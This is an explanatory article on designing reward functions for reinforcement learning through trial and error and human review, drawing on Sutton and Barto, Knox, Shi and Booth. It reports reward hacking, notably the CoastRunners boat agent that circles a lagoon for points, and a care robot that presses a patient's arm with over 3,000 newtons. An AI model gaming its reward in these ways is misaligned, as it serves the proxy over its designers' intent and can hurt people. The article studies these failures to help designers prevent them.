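# Designing reward functions by trial and error with periodic human review

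## What a reward function is and why designers keep revising it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and receives a number that scores the result. A training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely, so the agent learns without being shown the correct action. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list Go, chess, poker, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models among the method's successes.

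The reward function is the rule that produces the score. People usually write it by hand, as a formula or a few lines of code, and it is the training algorithm's only standard of good and bad behaviour. With a first version, the agent usually learns either nothing or something the designer did not want. So designers train an agent, look at its behaviour and change the reward function, often many times. Researchers call this cycle iterative reward design.

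### Policies, rewards and returns

At each discrete time step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a single number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Sutton and Barto (2018) give some typical rewards in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes. A robot that collects empty cans gets +1 per can and 0 otherwise, perhaps with a deduction for bumping into things. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

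Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Take a run of five steps with rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.5 (the numbers come from an exercise in Sutton and Barto). The first reward counts in full, the next at a half, then a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth:

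G = −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2

Without discounting, the same run would return 12. Either way, the agent benefits from accepting the loss of 1 at the start, because larger rewards follow.

The discount factor, γ, can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 one step later. The later reward is worth 2γ, so the agent should wait only if γ is above 0.5. Knox calculates the effect of discounting for a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. Even at γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its face value, and one 46 seconds ahead for a hundredth. A heavy penalty for something a minute away therefore has almost no effect on what the car should do now.

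Each reward in a reward function can look sensible while their sum still ranks whole runs wrongly. In Knox's driving example, the car earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, which are the right signs. But a car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of +3, while a car that stays parked has 0, so the reward function ranks the run that crashes higher.

### The designer's own measure of success

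Designers judge the finished agent by a task metric, which is separate from the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated design methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, illustrates the difference with a robot arm that must lift a cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. The task metric is the share of attempts that end in a full two-second hold, while the training reward has separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding the cube. An agent could raise its return substantially by reaching and lifting the cube without ever completing a hold, which would leave the task metric at zero.

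Sutton and Barto advise something close to training directly on the task metric. They argue that a reward should convey what the designer wants, but not how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, reached a less tidy answer. They borrowed a distinction from evolution, where natural selection "judges" an animal by its reproductive success but the animal itself feels hunger, thirst and curiosity. They called the designer's measure fitness, and they defined the best reward function as the one whose agent achieves the most of it. In the notation that later researchers use, with small simplifications:

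best reward = arg max over R of E[ F( A(R) ) ]

In the formula, R is one candidate reward function. A is the training procedure, which takes R and produces an agent. F is the task metric, which scores the agent's behavior. E averages over random variation, since two training runs with the same reward can turn out differently, and "arg max" picks the candidate with the highest average. Singh and colleagues also averaged over a range of environments, and they scored the agent over its entire lifetime, including while it was still learning. Early successes therefore count toward the score, which favors rewards that speed up learning.

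Singh and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the best reward function can differ from the task metric. The agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the task metric, is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

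Many of these beat every reward function based on food alone. The simplest translation of the task metric, a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for being neither. It therefore penalised a hungry agent by an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although the designers did not care about thirst. All the reward functions that outdid the food-only ones penalised thirst in the hungry agent, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some functions rewarded quenched thirst so much that the agent ate too seldom.

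This was a toy world with a very simple learning algorithm, so the result gives no guidance on the right numbers for a robot. It does show that a designer with a perfect task metric may still do better by training on something else. Because A(R) means training an agent on R and observing the result, a designer can't determine a candidate's value from its formula alone. Singh and colleagues could try every candidate on their list, but the designer of a robot's reward, with a dozen weights that can each take any value, can only test a few candidates and hope to learn from them. Changing A or the environment can also change which reward is best, since the definition depends on both.

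### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward that states the goal exactly tends to be sparse, meaning it arrives only at rare events such as success at the end of a task. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form as 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

A reward given only for success is hard to learn from because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. If success takes one particular sequence of ten moves with four options at each, a random agent finds it about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt earns zero, and the algorithm has no basis for ranking one action above another. Even after a success, a single number at the end doesn't show which earlier actions contributed to it.

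Sutton and Barto recount a case from 2016 in which Reddy and three co-authors trained a simulated glider to climb on columns of rising air. The obvious reward was the altitude gained, given at the end of each flight, with a large penalty for touching the ground. Learning failed with this reward when each flight lasted two and a half minutes, or 150 decisions. The researchers tried alternatives and chose one that combined the vertical speed of the wind and its vertical acceleration at every step. The goal was still to gain altitude, and these measurements helped indicate where the glider could do so. With the new reward, learning converged within a few hundred flights, and the glider almost stopped hitting the ground.

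A reward is dense if it gives informative feedback at most steps, as the glider's does. Designers usually make a sparse reward denser by adding terms for intermediate progress. For a robot that must grasp an object, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests terms for how close the gripper is to the object, whether it touches the object and how high the object is. A random agent will sometimes move the gripper a little closer to the object, so it gets useful feedback within its first few attempts.

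Sparse rewards can also leave out part of the goal. In another of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it never gets faster. Every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. Giving −1 per step instead fixes this, because the return is then minus the number of steps taken to escape.

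Each term added to make a reward denser gives the agent another way to earn reward, whether or not it leads to the goal. Certain kinds of added term provably leave the best policy unchanged, but the terms that designers add by feel usually carry no such guarantee. The designer must choose between a reward that is easy to learn from but may encourage the wrong behavior and one that reflects the goal but gives the agent very little to learn from. Booth and colleagues note that practitioners seldom follow the textbook advice here, and that Sutton and Barto depart from it in one of their own algorithms by adding a bonus to encourage exploration.

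### The boat that never finished the race

Reward hacking is scoring well on the written reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case, in which they trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets laid out beside the route, and none for progress along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used it as the reward.

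The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Although the agent did not finish the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

This behaviour was very successful by the measure used in training. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and it had worked well enough for human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classes the targets as a badly designed aid to learning, because the points for hitting them made circling the best policy instead of racing. It attributes the fault to how the task was specified, not to the learning algorithm. A weaker algorithm might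 never have discovered the lagoon. Designers therefore can't safely treat a reward function as finished, since one that has worked well for years may fail when somebody trains a better agent on it.

### The loop, and where people enter it

Iterative reward design is a practical way to search for the best reward, as Singh and colleagues define it, when designers can't try every candidate. It has four stages.

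1. Propose: write a candidate reward function.
2. Train: let an agent learn under it.
3. Judge: measure the agent on the task metric and look at what it does.
4. Revise: change the reward in the light of what went wrong, and train again.

The robot arm with the cube illustrates one round of this process. Suppose the trained arm manages a full hold in four attempts out of ten. From the score of 0.4, the designer can tell that something is wrong but not what. The designer then watches the recorded attempts and sees that the arm lifts the cube to the right height but immediately drops it, so they raise the weight on holding and start another training run. Practitioners jokingly call this method "graduate student descent". In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

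People have two roles in reward design. As authors, they write the reward function and choose the task metric, the discount factor and the training environment. As reviewers, they periodically examine the agent's behaviour and decide whether the reward still reflects what they intended. The review interval is the amount of training or time between these checks. Language models can now do much of the work in both roles, though somebody still has to decide what the task is.

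Designers use human reviewers because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one. Nobody at OpenAI thought to write a rule against circling in a lagoon, but a person watching the boat for a minute would have seen the problem. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented the circling.

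Human reviewers can also find faults in the evaluation itself. During the work for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an automated judge was scoring video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered. Human inspection revealed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. But people can also miss things when they watch video. Two of the researchers rated trained agents on how fully they had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score on ordinary robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly on simulated care tasks such as scratching a patient's itch (0.36). The study was very small, with only two raters, but they plausibly suggest that the gap arises because success in the care tasks depends partly on how hard the robot presses, which video does not show. Reviewers therefore also need force readings to catch excessive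 pressure. One agent that scored well at scratching had at some point pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

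## Choosing the terms and weights of a first reward function

A first reward function is usually a weighted sum. The designer picks some measurable quantities, such as distance covered and collisions, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Testing a bad choice requires a training run, so it is worth finding as many mistakes as possible before training. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for this stage that they hope people without training in reinforcement learning can follow. Their main example is a car that takes passengers to a destination.

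### From stated objectives to measurable outcomes

The designer begins by listing everything the task seems to require. For the car, the list includes avoiding traffic, construction and tolls, taking fuel-efficient routes, and driving safely and smoothly. The designer then asks why each objective matters, and keeps asking until the answers lead to nothing more basic. Avoiding traffic and construction saves time. Avoiding tolls and saving fuel both save money. Driving safely reduces collisions, and driving smoothly reduces passengers' discomfort. That leaves four fundamental objectives: time, cost, collisions and discomfort.

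Asking "why" keeps the reward free of the designer's assumptions about how to drive. A penalty for traffic would discourage the agent from taking a congested road even when that road is the fastest. If the reward penalizes trip time instead, the agent can learn when traffic is worth avoiding.

Each fundamental objective then needs at least one measurable outcome. Trip duration and trip cost are easy to measure. Shi and Knox suggest measuring discomfort with a passenger satisfaction score, and collisions with peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The choice for collisions is odd, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has a high peak acceleration and no collision, while a heavy car may barely slow down when it hits a cyclist. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found two published driving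 rewards that penalise hard braking, and warn that this can conflict with safety. They recommend a penalty for the collision itself, which can vary with its severity and with what the car hit, plus a continuous term for risky driving.

Shi and Knox also suggest remedies for poor proxies. If an objective has no measurable proxy, the designer can break it into more concrete parts. If the agent could game a proxy, the designer can add others, so that the agent can raise all of them only by doing something close to the intended behaviour. Adding proxies only helps if they fail in different ways.

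Even a simple outcome can be hard to measure well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider measuring progress as the share of the route completed. By this measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

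### Dropping outcomes that their causes already cover

The list of measurable outcomes is usually longer than the designer wants, and some entries overlap. Shi and Knox therefore draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A selection of outcomes covers an outcome if it includes that outcome or covers all of its direct causes. An outcome with no causes in the graph must be selected to be covered.

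Suppose that route length and traffic delay together determine trip duration. A designer who measures both doesn't need to measure duration. A designer who only wants to account for duration can measure it alone. Each outcome has a cost, such as the expense of measuring it, and the procedure looks for the lowest-cost set of outcomes that covers everything on the designer's list. Shi and Knox prove that a set works exactly when it blocks every path from the root causes to the outcomes on the list. Finding the lowest-cost set is a standard network-flow problem that computers solve quickly.

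If the designer leaves a cause out of the graph, the reward can miss part of an outcome. The graph shows which quantities influence an outcome but not by how much. The energy of a collision, for instance, grows with the square of speed, so a fixed weight on speed can't represent it accurately. Replacing an outcome with its causes can also bring back the assumptions that the "why" questions removed, because a cause is often a means to the outcome.

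### Fitting the weights by asking for preferences

Few people can say how much weight a minute should have relative to a dollar, but many can choose between two trips. Shi and Knox create pairs of hypothetical outcomes and ask a person which outcome in each pair is better. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doesn't change how the outcomes rank.

In an invented example, a reward has two terms, time and cost, and the designer believes that a saved minute is worth between $0 and $2. The first question offers a choice between a 30-minute trip for $10 and a 20-minute trip for $20. A person who picks the slower trip values a minute at less than $1. The next question lowers the price of the faster trip to $15. If the person now picks it, they value a minute at between 50 cents and $1. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about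 a fifth of a cent.

With more terms, the possible weights form a region in a space with one dimension per term, and each answer cuts part of it away. Shi and Knox choose each question so that the cut passes near the middle of what remains. Existing results in optimisation then guarantee that the number of questions is O(n log κ), where n is the number of terms and κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the error the designer will accept. Doubling the number of terms slightly more than doubles the bound, while making the error ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of questions per term. Because the notation leaves out a constant factor, a designer can't use it to predict whether the process will take 30 questions or 300.

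The guarantee also assumes that the person answers every question according to one fixed weighted sum. But people make mistakes and change their minds. A wrong answer to the first question about the trips would put the value of a minute above $1, and no later answer could bring it back down.

Shi and Knox support the method mathematically and report no user study or trained agent. The closest experimental evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They also fitted linear weights to preferences between imagined outcomes, in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. To make the comparisons easier, each pair of outcomes differed in at most two features. They then measured how closely the fitted reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the ranking from a known "true" reward,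 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

In one of the insulin tasks, the reward scored 0.85 when a language model labelled the preferences from a realistic written description of the objectives, and 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. Direct writing did better in one of the traffic tasks. Imagined outcomes needed no more labels than real runs did. But all the labels came from the known reward or from a language model, and the main experiments with the known reward used 1,000 or 2,000 of them, which is a lot for a person to provide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. A designer who tunes weights by hand can use the same score to track agreement with human preferences, as in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*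 (2026).

### Eight checks on a draft reward

Designers can test a reward for common faults, however they arrived at it. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these, the focus papers, in more depth and wrote to their authors for missing details. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

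| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a way of acting, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 focus papers among them discussed such a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two runs the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
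| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that raises their return | No blatant disasters; one mild case |
| Missing terms | Something people care about has no term | No count given |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's results | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details that define the task | 9 of 10 failed |

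The shaping terms rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are often good habits, but a car should change lanes to give an erratic driver more room. Whether a term is shaping can be a matter of judgement. Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping a distance from other vehicles as shaping, while Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a similar term as part of the definition of safety.

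Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing a crash halfway to the destination with staying parked, as in the driving example from Knox's slides. One of the seven reward functions that ranked the crash higher came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts less than a thousandth of a point for a crash that wrecks the car. They estimate that a car that drives 500 metres and crashes has a return of 501, while a parked car has a return of 0.

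The mild loophole came from a racing game in which the reward penalised distance from the middle of the track. The paper notes that the trained cars kept to the middle instead of taking the best racing line. Knox and colleagues suspect they found nothing worse because designers had already removed the obvious loopholes by trial and error.

If the reward function for a self-driving car has no term for passenger comfort, the agent has no reason to avoid violent acceleration that gets the car to its destination sooner. Terms can also overlap. If one penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. The designer can fix this by limiting the collision penalty to harm to people and other property.

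Knox and colleagues' check on trial and error treats revising the reward function as a warning sign, which may seem harsh when almost everyone does it. They object to changing the definition of the task to suit the agent that is trying to solve it. They accept changes to a separate shaping reward, and changes made because the designer learned something about what they want by watching an agent.

Most of these checks need no training run, and comparing crashing with parking takes a few lines of arithmetic. Broader checks are harder because, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, nobody can verify by hand that a driving reward never encourages bad behaviour. They call for automatic tests that search for critical situations.

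### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank success, parking and crashing in the right order and still accept far too many crashes. The check on risk tolerance finds the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose that a completed trip returns 10, a crash returns −5 and staying parked returns 0. (These numbers are invented.) If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking tie when

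10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 0

which gives q = 10/15, or about 67 per cent. The reward favours driving until two trips in three end in a crash. In general,

highest accepted crash probability = (success − parked) / (success − crash)

where each word stands for the return of that outcome. With a crash at −50, the limit is 10/60, or about 17 per cent, still far worse than any human driver. To set the limit at one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million. Even that can fail in practice, because some training algorithms clip large rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a crash costs no more than a successful trip earns.

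Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on a reward that Isele and colleagues published for crossing intersections. The reward is −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. With steps of a fifth of a second, a four-second crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until a 20-second time limit returns −1. Driving and waiting therefore have equal expected returns when the chance of a crash is 1.8/10.9, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes in almost one crossing in six.

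This was one of only two rewards out of nine that ranked the crash below staying parked. The other was stricter but still accepted about one crash per kilometre. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. But even the strictest reward would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as those drivers have, so better assumptions are unlikely to change the conclusion.

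One practical reason to keep crash penalties low is that an untrained agent crashes constantly and, under a heavy penalty, may learn not to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, treating the reduction as temporary shaping.

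### What a weighted sum can express

The weighted sum remains the usual form in driving research, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). It is easy to read, and Shi and Knox's method of fitting weights depends on it. If every weight is positive, no other policy can do better than the best policy on one term without doing worse on another. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on this classical result.

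When a reward is a weighted sum of terms, some sensible compromises are out of reach whatever the weights. In an invented example, one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always totals 4 and one of the other two always totals at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes the same limit for an agent with a task reward and an ethics reward. Capping the average number of violations doesn't remove the limit, because the usual way to enforce the cap is to adjust a weight during training.

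If only averages matter, it is reasonable to reject the balanced policy, which scores 4 for both speed and comfort. Tossing a coin to choose between the extreme policies averages 5 for both. But a passenger who takes one trip would then get either a slow ride or a rough one, and might reasonably prefer a ride that is tolerable in both respects.

A weighted sum also lets a gain on one term offset a loss on any other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this where a requirement, such as safety or privacy, should be non-negotiable. One alternative is to rank the objectives and consider a lower one only when the higher ones are satisfied. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) favours such a ranking for driving. However, a strict ranking with safety at the top would prevent the car from ever moving, since any movement adds some risk. Designers therefore set a threshold at which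 each objective counts as satisfied, and Abouelazm and colleagues note that designers have to tune these thresholds by hand, much like weights. Another option, used by the driving method CaRL, is to reward mainly route completion and handle violations by ending the run or multiplying the reward by a penalty factor.

Some of these limits come from the choice of terms more than from adding them together. For example, success might mean arriving without a collision, and no sum of an arrival term and a collision term captures that exactly. The designer can define a single term that gives a reward only when the agent arrives without colliding. Shi and Knox make the same point about linear rewards in general, noting that the terms themselves can be nonlinear.

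Even with well-chosen terms, a reward that gives one number per step based only on that step cannot express some tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that these include most tasks that combine several objectives other than by a weighted sum, most tasks where risk matters as well as the average outcome, and most tasks that depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Fixing the weights in advance also means the designer may have to train a new policy if priorities change later, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out.

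Designers can rely less on personal judgment by expressing every outcome as a financial gain or loss to everyone affected, as Knox and colleagues suggest. The terms then share a unit and need no weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, would need new estimates of what people would pay to avoid them.

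For a first draft, Knox recommends a linear reward and says designers should "stubbornly try to make it work". That seems sensible, as long as the designer first checks the task for a hard limit or a condition that the terms don't capture.

### Discounting and the end of an episode

The same terms and weights can define different tasks if the rules for ending an episode (a single run from start to finish) change, because those rules affect which behaviour earns the most. Isele and colleagues used a 20-second limit at open intersections but a 60-second limit where the car's view was blocked. With the same reward function, waiting out the longer limit returns −3 instead of −1. If the other returns stay the same, the highest crash probability at which crossing still returns more than waiting rises from about 17 to 35 per cent.

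It also matters whether a crash ends the episode. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reward function subtracts 1 for each second of waiting and 10 for a crash, and that a crash ends the episode. A car that would be stuck behind an obstacle for more than ten seconds then gets a higher total reward by driving into it. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this failure in rewards that penalise delay.

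Adding the same number to every reward does not change the best behavior when all runs have the same length, but it may reverse it when a run can end early. For example, an agent that gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal does best by getting there quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the agent gets +1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

A time limit may be part of the task, like a delivery deadline, or just a way to keep training runs short. Knox and colleagues suspect that most limits in the driving papers exist for convenience. When a limit is only for convenience, the training algorithm should not treat the cut-off as a real ending. Knox's slides advise adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

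The discount factor also has two roles. As part of the task definition, it determines how designers rank finished policies. As a setting of the training algorithm, it makes learning more stable, but the algorithm then optimises something slightly different from the task. Knox advises against discounting in the definition of any task that ends, even if the training algorithm uses a discount factor.

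How quickly a discount factor shrinks future rewards depends on the length of a time step. At γ = 0.99, a reward shrinks to a tenth of its value in 23 seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second, but in more than seven and a half minutes with the two-second steps used in one of the focus papers. The check for an incomplete description therefore covers the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the step length. Only one of the ten focus papers, by Liang and colleagues, described all four thoroughly. It used γ = 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so the penalty for a collision 2.2 seconds ahead was discounted to a tenth.

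## Revising the reward by hand after watching the agent

Checking a reward function on paper catches some faults before training, but others only show up in the trained agent's behaviour, and most designers rely on finding them there. Nearly all the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues designed rewards by trial and error, as did all the autonomous-driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues.

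Knox and colleagues worried that this process fits the reward to the conditions in which it was tuned. A designer judges each version by the results of one algorithm, probably after a fairly short training run. The designer then uses the final version in a longer run, or other researchers use it with other algorithms, and nobody knows how well it works there. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences. Booth and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same people, carried out the first study.

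### A small world with a known answer

Their experiments use Hungry Thirsty, a shorter version of the food-and-water grid from Singh and colleagues. An episode lasts 200 steps, walls block some moves, and the agent is hungry unless it has just eaten. As before, a thirsty agent can't eat, thirst returns with a one in ten chance at each step, and the task metric is the number of steps without hunger.

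Booth and colleagues write the four numbers of a reward function as a list, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

Using the task metric itself as the reward gives [0, 0, 1, 1]. The world is small enough that a computer can work out the best policy for any such list directly from the rules. Researchers can therefore tell whether a reward describes the wrong task or describes the right task but is hard to learn from. With a real robot, they would just see the agent fail in either case.

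### Reward overfitting

A reward function is overfitted if it beats an alternative in the settings the designer tried but loses to it across the wider range of settings where people might use it. Booth and colleagues call each setting a learning context. It consists of an algorithm, the algorithm's adjustable numbers and an environment. In symbols, r₁ is overfitted to the contexts D₁ if there is some other reward function r₂ for which

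M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of contexts and M is the average task metric of agents trained with that reward. The definition adapts the usual idea of overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples closely and then does badly on new ones.

To find out how common this is, Booth and colleagues built 5,196 reward functions by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropping combinations that obviously described the wrong task. They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Then they ranked the reward functions by how much the agents had eaten over 2,000 training episodes. They repeated the experiment with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far each new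 experience shifts the agent's estimates.

The rankings were almost unrelated. Booth and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two rankings put the same reward function ahead in each possible pair. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if agreements and disagreements are equal in number. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.11 between the two learning rates. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

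The same reward function could perform very differently depending on the discount factor, γ. With the rewards [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps not hungry at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. The best reward function also changed, from [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] at γ = 0.99 to [−1, −1, 0, 1] at γ = 0.5.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained agents on each of 107 reward functions written by human experts, using Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. The closest pair was PPO and A2C, and the best reward for both was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

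Some of this disagreement is probably noise. An average over ten agents is rough, so a second round with identical settings would also have changed the ranking somewhat. With the list [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents had spent about 232,000 of a million steps without hunger and A2C agents only 107. When this comparison was retested in 30 new trials, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as one would expect when retesting an extreme case, but it was still very large.

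The lowest discount factor also changes the task, not just how the agent learns. At γ = 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for about 0.2 per cent of its value, so the agent has almost no reason to walk to it. Failure there is weak evidence against a reward that works at 0.99. Comparing the two learning rates is fairer because they don't change the task, and the rankings were almost as unrelated.

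Overfitting matters to researchers even if they never deploy an agent. They often test part of an algorithm by removing it and checking whether performance drops. If somebody tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

### Thirty experts and a task that needed no shaping

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards for the same task. They recruited 30 participants from four US research universities, including 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward function and an algorithm with its settings, trained at least three agents, and talked through their decisions. Food and water were placed at random for each new agent, and participants had to write a reward that worked for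 every placement. They received $40, and could earn another $10 if their final agent ranked among the ten best.

Although every available algorithm could learn directly from the task metric, 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards. They tried about four different lists of rewards on average.

The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, and compared it with the policy for the task metric. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to as much eating as the task metric did. With them in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did, so more than half of the experts had submitted a reward that described the wrong task in some layouts. The first 12 participants had a 6 × 6 grid, and the researchers cut it to 4 × 4 after watching them struggle. On the smaller grid, 10 of 18 rewards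 worked in the hardest layout, compared with 4 of 12 on the larger one.

The researchers then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an abandoned reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger (out of a million). Fifteen of the 22 met this criterion. Participant P20, for example, dropped [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored about 138,000 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored about 1,000.

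This test is looser than the formal definition. A loss on one of three algorithms is enough to fail, and the test doesn't check whether the submitted reward did better in the participant's own setup, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen a worse reward. All 15 had a better reward in their notebooks and did not recognise it.

Most of the invalid rewards came from ranking the four conditions by how good it is to be in them. In the session notes, 83 per cent of participants described doing this. P25 reasoned roughly that having neither problem is best, so it gets 1; being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger; and having both problems is worst, so it gets −1. The result, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], is a reasonable ranking of the conditions. But an agent maximises the sum of rewards over a whole episode, and only 30 per cent of participants said anything to suggest they had considered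 this.

### Why P25's agent stays at the water

According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under P25's reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is in the far corner of the 4 × 4 grid, nine steps from the water, and the agent is at the water and not thirsty. Its chance of crossing without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. If it does become thirsty on the way, it can't eat and has to walk back at −1 per step. But even a lucky trip pays badly:

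| Part of a lucky trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry only | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating until thirst returns | 10 on average | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 2.35 |
| Staying at the water instead | 28 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |

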